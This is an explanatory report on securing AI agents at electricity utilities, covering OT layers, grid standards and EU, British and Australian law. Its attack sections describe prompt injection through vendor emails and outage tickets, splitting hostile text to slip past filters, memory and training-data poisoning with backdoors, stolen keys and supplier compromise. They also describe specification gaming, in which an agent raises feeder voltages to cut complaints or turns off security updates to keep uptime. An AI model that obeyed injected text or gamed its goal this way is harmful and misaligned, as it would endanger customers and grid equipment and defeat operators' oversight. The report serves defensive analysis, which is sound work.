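# Security standards, penetration testing and encryption for AI agents in critical infrastructure

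## AI agents in critical infrastructure and how they can be attacked

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. The organisations that run these services have used computers in their offices and machinery for decades, and some are now adding AI agents. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. A tool can be any program the model can operate, such as a mailbox, a database or the software that schedules repair crews.

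AI agents expose a utility to the ordinary risks of networked software, because each one has accounts, keys and connections that an intruder can abuse. A less familiar risk is that someone may be able to steer an agent by inserting text into the material it works on, because most current agents run on a language model, which takes in instructions and working material as one stream of text. Utilities can draw on security standards, some of which are legally binding. They can also commission penetration tests, in which specialists attack a defined system within agreed limits to find its weaknesses, and encrypt their messages so that outsiders cannot read them and, with the right kind of encryption, cannot change them unnoticed. How well these measures work depends on what the agent can access or control and who can reach it.

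### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Its basic unit in industry is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs a pump, breaker or valve. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, the layer above the controllers, gathers readings from many PLCs, shows them to operators and sends the operators' commands back to the PLCs.

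An AI agent consists of a language model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies. Some agents can also start further agents to handle pieces of a task. An attacker might get in through any of these parts.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort industrial networks into layers, from level 0 at the equipment to level 5 at the corporate network. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses the model to show where AI fits. The AI uses in the table below come from that document, and the middle column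 gives typical equipment at an electricity utility.

| Purdue level | At an electricity utility | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Voltage sensors, breaker mechanisms | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, the controller on a voltage regulator | Small pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
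| 2: local supervisory | SCADA servers, operators' screens | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | The historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Email, outage tickets, work orders | Language models and agents for business workflows, threat detection across IT and OT data |

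Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data that the utility has exported from the OT network. CISA and the other agencies describe this as typical practice, and their guidance is voluntary.

The split makes engineering sense. A small predictive model at level 1 might have only two possible outputs, "fault" and "no fault", and an engineer can work out in advance what happens after each. A language model can produce any text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can give different outputs. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

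The levels show where software runs, but they only partly show what it can affect. An agent on an office server at level 4 may have permission to request a change at level 1. This makes it another source of commands for the equipment, even though it looks like office software on a network diagram.

### Why availability and safety come before secrecy

Security specialists aim to protect three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). Offices tend to put confidentiality first, while OT engineers usually put availability first and confidentiality last. OT engineers also add physical safety, which office systems rarely affect.

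In operational technology (OT), a loss of availability or safety can do more harm than a disclosure of data. Little happens if a stranger learns the voltage on a suburban feeder (the line that carries power from a substation to its customers), but a clinic may lose power if the feeder goes dead, and someone may die if a breaker closes while a crew is working on the line. In their table of AI risks in OT, CISA and its partners repeatedly list lost availability and danger to physical safety as consequences, but never disclosure of data.

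This ordering changes which defences make sense. An office can disconnect a suspicious laptop and restore access later if the suspicion was wrong, but locking out a control room operator during a storm could itself cause an outage. Restarting a controller to install a security update may mean stopping the process it runs. A security check that takes one second is harmless for email but may be too slow for equipment that must react to a fault.

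Secrecy still has some importance because network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years, and the agencies ask operators to protect them as a priority. But they are useful mostly because they make a later attack on availability or safety easier.

### What utilities have deployed so far

It is hard to establish how many utilities run AI agents, and there is less evidence about agents that operate closer to the equipment. The highest figures come from a survey of IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, which S&P Global (2026) published in March. In it, 27% of respondents said agentic AI was fully integrated across their organisation, and another 33% said particular departments or projects had adopted it, compared with 18% and 27% across all industries. About a quarter of the AI projects that the energy companies had funded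 in the previous year aimed at full autonomy, meaning the AI would act without human intervention.

Those numbers are high for a cautious industry, but they are weak evidence. They are self-reported, S&P Global gives no sample size, and the survey does not distinguish agents that summarise invoices from agents that interact with OT. The projects also aimed for full autonomy but did not necessarily achieve it. Respondents classed 34% of the past year's AI initiatives as terminated, some after deployment.

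Surveys of AI in general, not just agents, find that it is used mostly for familiar tasks. T&D World's *Deloitte*, an article on the consultancy's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities, reports that the most mature uses were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that AI is also used to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Much of this work needs only predictive models, and none of it is evidence that an agent is acting on its own.

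Duke Energy is the clearest named case of a utility using AI agents. Its engineers use agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for interconnection studies, the analyses a utility carries out before connecting a new power plant to the grid. The agents prepare data and run the steps of a study, ordinary simulation software does the physics calculations, and the engineers make every final decision. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, AWS claims that data preparation time fell from about two weeks to hours. All of this is planning work, several steps removed from operating grid equipment.

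Research tools come closer to the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, showed two in March 2026 in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026*. One, called aLLarMa, lets operators ask questions about grid alarms in plain English, and its latest version suggests basic actions. The other, Raphson, uses a group of agents to work on a planning study. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, configures batches of simulations and writes up the results. Both tools advise people, and Raphson works on models of the grid. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and AWS plan to try out AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's test control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded EPRI a research grant for a "Scalable Agentic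 Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, one of 278 projects it announced that day, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Because the award is for research, the engine is presumably some way from service.

None of these cases involves a language-model agent that sends commands to live grid equipment. Verdantix's *Market Insight* similarly describes adoption as speeding up where AI assists operators but still limited in real-time autonomous control. A utility could be running such an agent without disclosing it.

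Better evidence may soon come from New York, where regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' growing use of AI, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. On 17 September they ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The uses already public are routine: customer service and inspections at Consolidated Edison, a system at National Grid that frees up connection capacity for large customers, and analysis of drone data on vegetation at the New York Power Authority.

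### A running example

A hypothetical regional electricity utility has one AI agent. The agent and its settings are also hypothetical, and the agent can do somewhat more than any publicly documented one.

The agent reads outage tickets from customers and call-centre staff, email from equipment vendors, and sensor history that the utility copies from its historian. It uses these to draft work orders for repair crews. It may also request tap moves on voltage regulators. A voltage regulator is a transformer with a row of connection points, or taps. Moving from one tap to the next raises or lowers the voltage on a feeder by a small fixed amount, here 0.625%.

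The agent cannot move a tap directly. It sends each command to a policy gateway, a program outside the model that permits or refuses the command according to fixed rules. The gateway allows two steps per 15 minutes, and only while the voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 of its nominal value. If a feeder starts at nominal voltage, eight steps up bring it to the upper limit (8 × 0.625% = 5%), and the gateway would allow those steps in pairs at 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes. An attacker who fully controlled the agent could not cause a sudden surge, but could raise the voltage to its limit over 45 minutes using only permitted commands, assuming that demand on the feeder held steady.

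The usual argument for putting fixed rules at the gateway, rather than a second AI model or stricter instructions, is that a language model's output stays partly random and may include actions that cannot work, unless a deterministic check governs what the system executes. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) makes this argument for networks of connected devices, and it also applies fairly well to a feeder. A gateway that compares two numbers gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the text that reached the model.

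Even with the gateway, the design lets the agent do more than the security agencies recommend. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI control of OT without a human in the loop. A utility that followed this advice strictly would only let its agent draft work orders.

### Classes of attack

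Some attacks on the agent are ordinary network attacks. To intercept or alter messages, an attacker must get between two communicating machines. The attacker can then read the traffic, change it, or record a genuine command and resend it later. In the example, an attacker on the link between the gateway and a regulator changes "lower one step" to "raise one step". The gateway has already approved the original command, so its rules do not block the altered one.

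An attacker with stolen credentials can impersonate an agent without tampering with anyone's messages. An agent proves its identity to other programs with secret keys or tokens, and ASD's ACSC notes that attackers can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. An intruder who copies the key of the utility's agent can send his own tap requests. The gateway still limits him to two steps per 15 minutes, but its log records the agent as the sender, which may mislead an investigator for days.

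Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 78 papers on attacks and defences. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep instructions separate from content that the agent is only supposed to process. For example, a message to a utility might look like a vendor's maintenance notice but contain a line telling the reader to raise the voltage on a certain feeder immediately. A human clerk would find that odd, but an agent may file the request. It then becomes a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf.

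The attacker in this case needs only an address to write to, not a password or network access. Outage tickets would work as well as email, since any customer can open one. Filters that look for suspicious text help somewhat, but *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes attackers who split a malicious input into harmless-looking pieces to get past them. A filter that checks each ticket separately could miss an instruction spread across several tickets.

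Poisoned tools or memory work in a similar way but last longer. The text a tool returns to the model can contain instructions, and a misleading tool description can lead an agent to pick the wrong tool. An agent's memory stores notes from one session to the next. EPRI's Raphson, for instance, saves lessons from each session and facts about particular pieces of equipment, and it is meant to check whether a new memory contradicts an older one. Suppose an attacker uses an email to plant a false note in the memory of the utility's agent that the temperature sensor on one transformer always reads high. Weeks later, the agent leaves a real overheating warning out of a work order, even if the email has since been deleted.

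An attacker can compromise an agent before it starts work by poisoning its training data. Corrupting enough of the training examples can bias the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a certain input triggers it. *Downsides of Smartness* describes a language model that began to play down a turbine's overheating alerts during routine diagnostics, though this appears to be an illustration rather than a reported incident. Similarly, if the utility trains its model further on a doctored archive of old work orders, the agent may learn to rank every fault at one substation as minor.

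False sensor readings and adversarial inputs corrupt the data a model receives but leave the model itself unchanged. An adversarial input is data that an attacker has crafted so that a model misjudges it, such as a slightly altered temperature record that makes a failing transformer look healthy. A false reading can be much cruder, and it can mislead the gateway as well as the agent. For example, if a tampered sensor reports the voltage 3% of nominal too low, a feeder at 1.00 appears to be at 0.97. An uncompromised agent trying to correct this can take twelve steps up before the gateway stops it, with the reading at 1.045. The gateway applies its rules correctly, but because the reading is false, the true voltage is by then 1.075, well outside the band.

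Attacks through compromised suppliers are the remaining class, and the hardest for a utility to observe. The model, tools and sensors come from suppliers, and an attacker who breaks into one supplier may reach all of its customers. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. In the utility example, the attacker's code arrives in a routine update to the software that sorts outage tickets.

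These classes overlap, and a real attack would probably combine several. For example, a compromised supplier could deliver a poisoned model, and a prompt injection could cause the agent to reveal its key. The classes are still worth distinguishing because they call for different defences. Encryption, for instance, can protect a command on its way to the regulator, but it does not make a malicious email safe.

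### Harm that nobody instructed

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Xu and colleagues classify such failures as "endogenous" threats, which arise from flaws in the agent's own perception, reasoning or execution. They treat prompt injection, adversarial examples and poisoning separately, as the work of outside adversaries. Some endogenous failures are plain errors. For example, a language model may invent a plausible sensor reading, and the agent will draft a work order based on it.

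Others come from a goal that the agent satisfies too literally, which researchers call specification gaming. Guidance from ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. At the invented utility, a manager tells the agent to reduce the number of low-voltage complaints. The agent finds that complaints fall whenever voltage rises, and over several days it nudges one feeder after another towards 1.05. The gateway permits each step. The complaints stop, but the feeders now have no margin left for when demand drops and the voltage rises on its own.

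This case is harder for a security team to detect than theft or tampering because every identity and integrity check would pass. The agent is genuine and uses its own key, nobody has altered a message, and no hostile text has reached the model. A limit on the action itself might catch the problem, such as a rule about how long a feeder may stay near the edge of the band. An operator who looks at the trend and asks why might also catch it.

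It can also be difficult to tell afterwards which kind of event took place. Agents may act differently on identical prompts, so an engineer cannot count on reproducing the fault by running the same inputs again. The engineer would then need a good record of what the agent read and did, which few utilities seem to have. An expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did, or why. If such a utility found a feeder at 1.05 one morning, it would not know whether to look for an intruder or rewrite the agent's goal.

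## Laws and industrial standards that already apply

Hardly any of the security rules that bind an electricity utility mention AI agents. Most predate agents and were written for servers, controllers and staff. They can still apply to an agent as software on a regulated computer, as an account that can log in to one, or as a supplier's product. For the hypothetical utility, which rules apply often depends on whether its agent may request tap moves.

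### Four kinds of rule

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. Industry bodies write mandatory reliability standards, which gain legal force when a regulator approves them under a statute. Other technical standards are optional unless a utility's contract requires a supplier to meet them. A utility faces no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, although an investigator may later ask why it did.

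| Kind of rule | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU's AI Act | National authorities, with orders and fines |
| Mandatory reliability standard | The NERC CIP standards for the North American grid | The standards body and the federal regulator, with fines |
| Technical standard adopted by contract | IEC 62443 for industrial control systems | The other party to the contract |
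| Voluntary guidance | The advice on AI in OT from CISA and its partners | Nobody |

A document can move from one row to another. For instance, a regulator may require a technical standard as a condition of a licence, and the AI Act lets companies show compliance by following approved standards.

CISA and its partners tell operators to consider existing infrastructure regulation in any AI project, but warn that these rules fit AI poorly. Current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. Auditors may be unable to trace how an AI system reached a decision, and the system may not meet the safety standards required of operational technology (OT).

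### The North American grid standards

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the binding cybersecurity rules for the grid in the United States and most of Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes them. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and section 215 of the Federal Power Act makes them mandatory (FERC, 2026, Order No. 919). The maximum fine exceeds $1.5 million per violation per day.

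The standards protect the bulk electric system (BES), which is roughly the high-voltage network, usually 100 kilovolts and above, and the larger power stations connected to it. A power station connected at that voltage generally counts if one unit exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes or the whole plant exceeds 75, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's summary of recent audits.

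Most of the duties attach to BES Cyber Assets. NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2024) gives the revised definition, which covers both physical and virtual machines. A machine qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the BES needs to run reliably. The 15-minute limit was already in the Federal Register (2013) notice on an earlier version of the standards. The 15 minutes start when the machine acts wrongly or fails to act when needed, so it would still qualify even if an intruder had broken in a year earlier.

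Because the definition covers machines, the agent itself is not a BES Cyber Asset, but the server that runs it may be. The test covers misuse, and a server is misused when its agent follows instructions in a malicious email, even if the server itself works perfectly. The utility therefore has to consider prompt injection when it applies the test.

Without permission to request tap moves, the example agent only reads material and drafts work orders. A false work order might send a crew to the wrong substation but is unlikely to disturb the grid within 15 minutes, so the server falls outside the definition.

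With the permission, the agent easily meets the time limit, since the gateway lets it move a regulator two steps at once. The server probably still falls outside the CIP standards, because the regulators sit on feeders, which are local distribution equipment, and section 215 excludes local distribution. The standards cover a distribution utility only for particular equipment, such as large automatic load-shedding schemes. One standard, reproduced in NERC's *CIP v6 Updates*, also lists certain transmission-line protection systems and the paths that engineers use to restart the grid after a blackout. An attacker could therefore use the agent to damage customers' appliances across a suburb without touching anything that the CIP standards protect.

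The result would be different if the agent could also move taps on a transformer in the 138-kilovolt network. A few wrong tap changes could push transmission voltage outside its limits within minutes, so the agent's server would probably be a BES Cyber Asset. The gateway probably would be too, because anyone who misused it could send the same commands.

An agent can also come into scope because of where it runs or what it can read. If the utility moves the server inside the protected network of a medium- or high-impact control centre, many CIP duties apply to the server whatever the agent does. If the agent can read protected information about BES systems, such as certain network diagrams, the utility must authorise that access and revoke it when the agent no longer needs it.

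### Impact ratings and changing models

A utility groups its BES Cyber Assets into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact, depending on the facilities the system serves. Higher ratings bring stricter duties on staff access, network boundaries, software changes and suppliers. Under one criterion in CIP-002-8, the newest rating standard, a control centre is assessed by the total weighted value of the transmission lines it monitors and controls (Federal Register, 2026).

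When several companies share a system, its combined impact is easy to miss. In the audits that Ampyx Cyber summarises, FERC staff found affiliates and outside firms controlling several companies' generation from a single point. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had rated itself low-impact. A vendor that runs one agent service for ten small utilities could create the same problem, because each utility would see only its own part of the systems an attacker could reach.

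Low-impact systems have lighter duties, but these are growing. CIP-003-11 adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications (Federal Register, 2026). NERC was concerned about a coordinated attack on many small systems. FERC estimated that the change would affect 1,673 US entities and cost each of the 406 small ones about $34,000 in total. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC's January 2026 review found the grid increasingly dependent on low-impact systems.

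Rules written for fixed equipment suit language models less well. The change-management standard, CIP-010, requires a utility to record the software configuration of its more important systems and to approve changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can update a hosted model and change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record. Order No. 919 approved a revised CIP-010 that recognises other ways of managing change, mainly because virtual machines change so often. The revision may help a little, but a utility still cannot review updates that its vendor does not announce.

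The same order contains an exception that utilities may want to use for AI. If a system cannot perform a required action, the utility may choose its own equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings, and a utility might try to describe a vendor's model the same way. FERC worried that nobody would oversee these choices. It directed NERC to set criteria, to make utilities report each use of the exception, and to send FERC anonymised totals every year, but it did not require advance approval.

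The revised standards appear to begin on 1 July 2028. NERC's plan starts them in the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) instead gives 1 April 2028. Utilities may comply earlier if they notify their regional reliability body.

Cloud services may get their own rules. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100 series" of CIP standards that would run alongside the existing ones, and utilities would choose one series or the other for each asset. That would matter for agents because many utilities will rent a language model from a cloud provider and won't have their own server to inspect.

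### Zones, conduits and security levels

The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly develop IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The series has no voltage threshold, so a utility can apply it to the feeders that the CIP standards leave out. The utility can also write parts of the series into its contracts with the suppliers of the agent, the gateway and the voltage regulators.

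Under part 3-2 of the series, an engineer first defines the system and estimates what an attack on it could do, then divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets that share security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. After a more detailed risk assessment, the engineer gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

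| Level | Protects against | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | An employee opens the wrong screen and moves a tap |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A petty criminal tries stolen passwords on the remote-access page |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, control-system skills and moderate motivation | A criminal group studies how the regulators receive commands |
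| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, control-system skills and high motivation | A foreign intelligence service prepares for a year |

The engineer can set the level separately for seven areas of security, including user identification, system integrity, data confidentiality and availability. The zone containing the voltage regulators might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, in line with the usual priorities of OT engineers.

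The example agent reads email from strangers, so it should not share a zone with the regulators. A sensible design puts the agent, its mailbox and the ticket database in an office zone at level 2, and the regulators in a field zone at level 3. The gateway sits between them in its own small zone, also at level 3. The historian pushes sensor data out to the office zone. CISA and its partners recommend this arrangement because the AI system then needs no standing connection into the OT network. Tap requests travel the other way, through a single conduit that ends at the gateway. If the agent loses its permission to request tap moves, the engineer can delete that conduit.

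The levels are a poor measure of prompt injection because they rank attackers by skill and resources. A customer without skill or resources can put hostile text in an outage ticket, and the resulting tap request would pass even strong identification and integrity controls. Requirements that restrict what each account may do are more useful because they limit the damage. A supplier's level 3 certificate would therefore give the utility little information about whether an email can mislead the agent.

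### Three European laws

Separate EU laws regulate the utility, the maker of the product and the purpose of the AI system, and all three laws may apply to one agent.

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 applies to the utility. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, health, water and several other sectors. Each member state has to turn it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. Article 21 requires proportionate security measures, including access control, incident handling, supplier security and a policy on encryption. These requirements apply to all the networks and information systems that the utility uses in its operations or services, with no equivalent of the 15-minute test. The example agent is therefore in scope whether or not it has permission to request tap moves, and that permission affects only how much protection is proportionate.

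After a significant incident, the utility must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The 72-hour notification must include a first assessment of severity and impact. If a false vendor notice led the agent to raise the voltage on several feeders and customers' equipment failed, a utility that could not reconstruct what its agent read would have trouble writing even this first assessment.

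The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies mainly to manufacturers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. They must design these products securely, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period and provide security updates. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. A company that sells agent software to a utility would be a manufacturer under the Act. A utility that builds an agent only for its own use probably would not be, because it doesn't put the product on the market. A service that runs only in the cloud is also outside the Act, unless it performs remote processing that a covered product needs.

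The Act prohibits manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This could be difficult for makers of agents, because prompt injection is a known weakness of language models that nobody has fully fixed. Read literally, the rule could bar every agent that processes outside text. A manufacturer could reply that the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment of the whole product, and that a gateway that blocks harmful commands makes the weakness unexploitable in practice. This reading seems more workable, but it makes the manufacturer's case depend on the gateway, which the utility may have bought elsewhere or configured badly.

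The AI Act, also of 2024, classifies AI systems by intended purpose and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. Annex III, point 2 lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the 2024 text, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

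Without the tap permission, the example agent is probably not a safety component, because sorting tickets and drafting work orders are ordinary administrative tasks. It would come closer to being one if crews relied on it alone to pass on overheating warnings.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agent with the permission is a safety component. Voltage control is part of normal operation, so under the recital's narrow description the safety component is the gateway or the protective equipment behind it. Under the wider definition, the agent would qualify because a malfunction might damage property. A low cap on tap moves strengthens the argument that the agent is not a safety component. A utility planning for the long term would be prudent to assume that the agent is high-risk, because the next version may well have broader permissions.

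Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but a malicious email containing one is an input designed to make a model err. The article does not define "appropriate" with a number or a test.

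CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing a harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity, provisionally numbered prEN 18282, that is supposed to supply the detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. Where the Cyber Resilience Act also applies, a provider can instead satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting that act's core requirements. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved them to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

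Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Under Article 25, a utility can unintentionally become the provider if it buys a general office agent and connects it to equipment in a way that makes the agent high-risk. A small integration project could then bring the full set of duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

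### Britain and Australia

British utilities come under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which derive from the EU directive that preceded NIS2. Operators of essential services must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. The regulator Ofgem and the energy ministry jointly supervise the electricity sector. In November 2025 the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend the rules to more organisations, notably firms that manage IT for others. If such a firm ran the example agent for the utility, it would answer directly to a regulator. Many of the bill's changes depend on further regulations, so the 2018 rules remain the practical starting point.

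Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers electricity networks that serve at least 100,000 customers. The company responsible for a network must keep a written risk management programme for cyber, personnel, supply-chain and physical hazards, and its board must approve an annual report on the programme. The company must report cyber incidents within 12 hours if they have a significant impact on an essential service, and within 72 hours if they are less serious. As in Britain, the duties depend on the service, so they cover an agent on a distribution feeder even though the CIP standards would not.

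### When an operator always accepts the advice

Suppose the utility withdraws the agent's permission to request tap moves. The agent now shows each recommendation to a control room operator, who clicks "accept" or "reject". After six months the operator has accepted all 400 recommendations. A person formally makes every decision, but the feeder voltage is the same as if the agent had sent the commands itself.

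The NERC definition of a BES Cyber Asset makes no exception for systems whose output a human must act on. It depends on the effect that misusing the machine would have within 15 minutes, and NERC's guidance on applying it includes systems that show operators the state of the grid, such as alarm processing. An agent that advises a transmission control room could therefore run on a BES Cyber Asset, provided that operators normally act on its advice within minutes. The example utility's server remains outside the definition because its agent affects feeders, regardless of whether a person or the agent issues the commands.

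The AI Act is harder to apply. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task. Advice that an operator accepts 400 times out of 400 clearly influences the decision. But the classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which the provider largely sets in its instructions and sales material. A vendor can therefore honestly describe its product as decision support even if operators follow its advice without checking it. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, but this requirement does not cover a system that the provider has already classified as lower-risk.

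There is a reasonable case for treating advice more leniently. An operator has other instruments, can call a crew and may know that a feeder is under repair. Even an inattentive operator slows an attack down. The record of 400 acceptances is also weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because a careful operator would have accepted all the recommendations too if they were sound.

How well the operator works as a safeguard depends on how often they reject bad advice, which the utility could measure in a simulator. If the operator rejects only three of 20 dangerous recommendations mixed in with ordinary ones, the other 85% would have reached the equipment. A risk assessment under IEC 62443 could then credit the operator with stopping 15% of dangerous recommendations. CISA and its partners warn that people who depend on AI can miss safety information and lose the skill of working without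 it, so the rejection rate may fall over time. Until a utility has run such a test, it would do best to classify the advisory agent as if it controlled the regulators.

### What regulators did about AI in 2026

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have issued a binding rule on AI agents in 2026. FERC staff came closest in a 13 October report on CIP audits from the previous fiscal year. According to Ampyx Cyber, the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information. Staff placed the issue under three existing requirements of CIP-004, the standard on personnel and access. Any further practices they recommended are voluntary.

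The finding suggests that FERC staff already treat an AI tool's access as subject to audit under existing standards. It does not specify when a utility must repeat its checks. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reads the report as a warning that tools can gain capabilities that earlier reviews never assessed, and considers which updates should reopen an access approval or an impact rating. For the example agent, first allowing it to request tap moves would be an obvious case, while an unannounced improvement in the underlying model would be harder to judge.

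Some in the industry want CIP-004 to accommodate agents explicitly. But a commentator on Energy Central argued in February that utilities should never treat an agent like an employee who has passed a background check and completed security training, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or fix the problems found in it. He concluded that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the BES. This is a strong argument against giving an agent unrestricted access, but it is weaker when the agent is behind a gateway, because the utility can audit the gateway's fixed rules even if it cannot audit the model.

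Liability is similarly unsettled. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) raises the question of whether a reliability violation caused by an AI system brings the same exposure as one caused by a human decision. In energy trading, FERC's enforcement office told companies in a report of 19 November that reliance on AI is no defence against a charge of market manipulation, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). That guidance does not cover grid operations, but FERC would probably reject the same defence from a utility.

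Other official work has been preparatory or about a different subject. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees reliability standards in most of Texas, gave an introductory talk on AI in March. Its slides said AI "supports human decisions", which leaves out agents that act by themselves. NERC joined an EPRI project to build a shared risk framework with levels of autonomy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for AI data centres and similar facilities by the end of the year. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) attributes the order to concern about sudden swings in these facilities' electricity demand. The order does not address software that helps run the grid.

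State commissions regulate the local distribution that section 215 excludes, so they are more likely to set rules for the example agent. As of August, none had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In September, New York ordered a full inventory, which will cover any agents that utilities there have on distribution feeders.

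## Security guidance written for AI agents

While regulators apply older rules to AI agents, security agencies and standards bodies have been writing new advice about AI. Almost all of it is voluntary, although a regulator or a contract can make parts of it binding. Some of it is unfinished. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes most of the US government's cybersecurity guidelines, plans security controls for AI agents, but its project page listed no draft on 20 October 2026.

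### The term "super intelligence"

US federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order President Trump issued on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an ordinary AI agent. Researchers, by contrast, usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human.

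According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order covers new reports, websites and policy documents but does not require agencies to alter older ones, so anyone searching for federal guidance on AI will need to try both terms. The abbreviation "SI" can also mislead, because in NIST's main catalogue of security controls it stands for "system and information integrity". Control SI-10, for example, is a rule about checking the input to any kind of software.

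### The main documents

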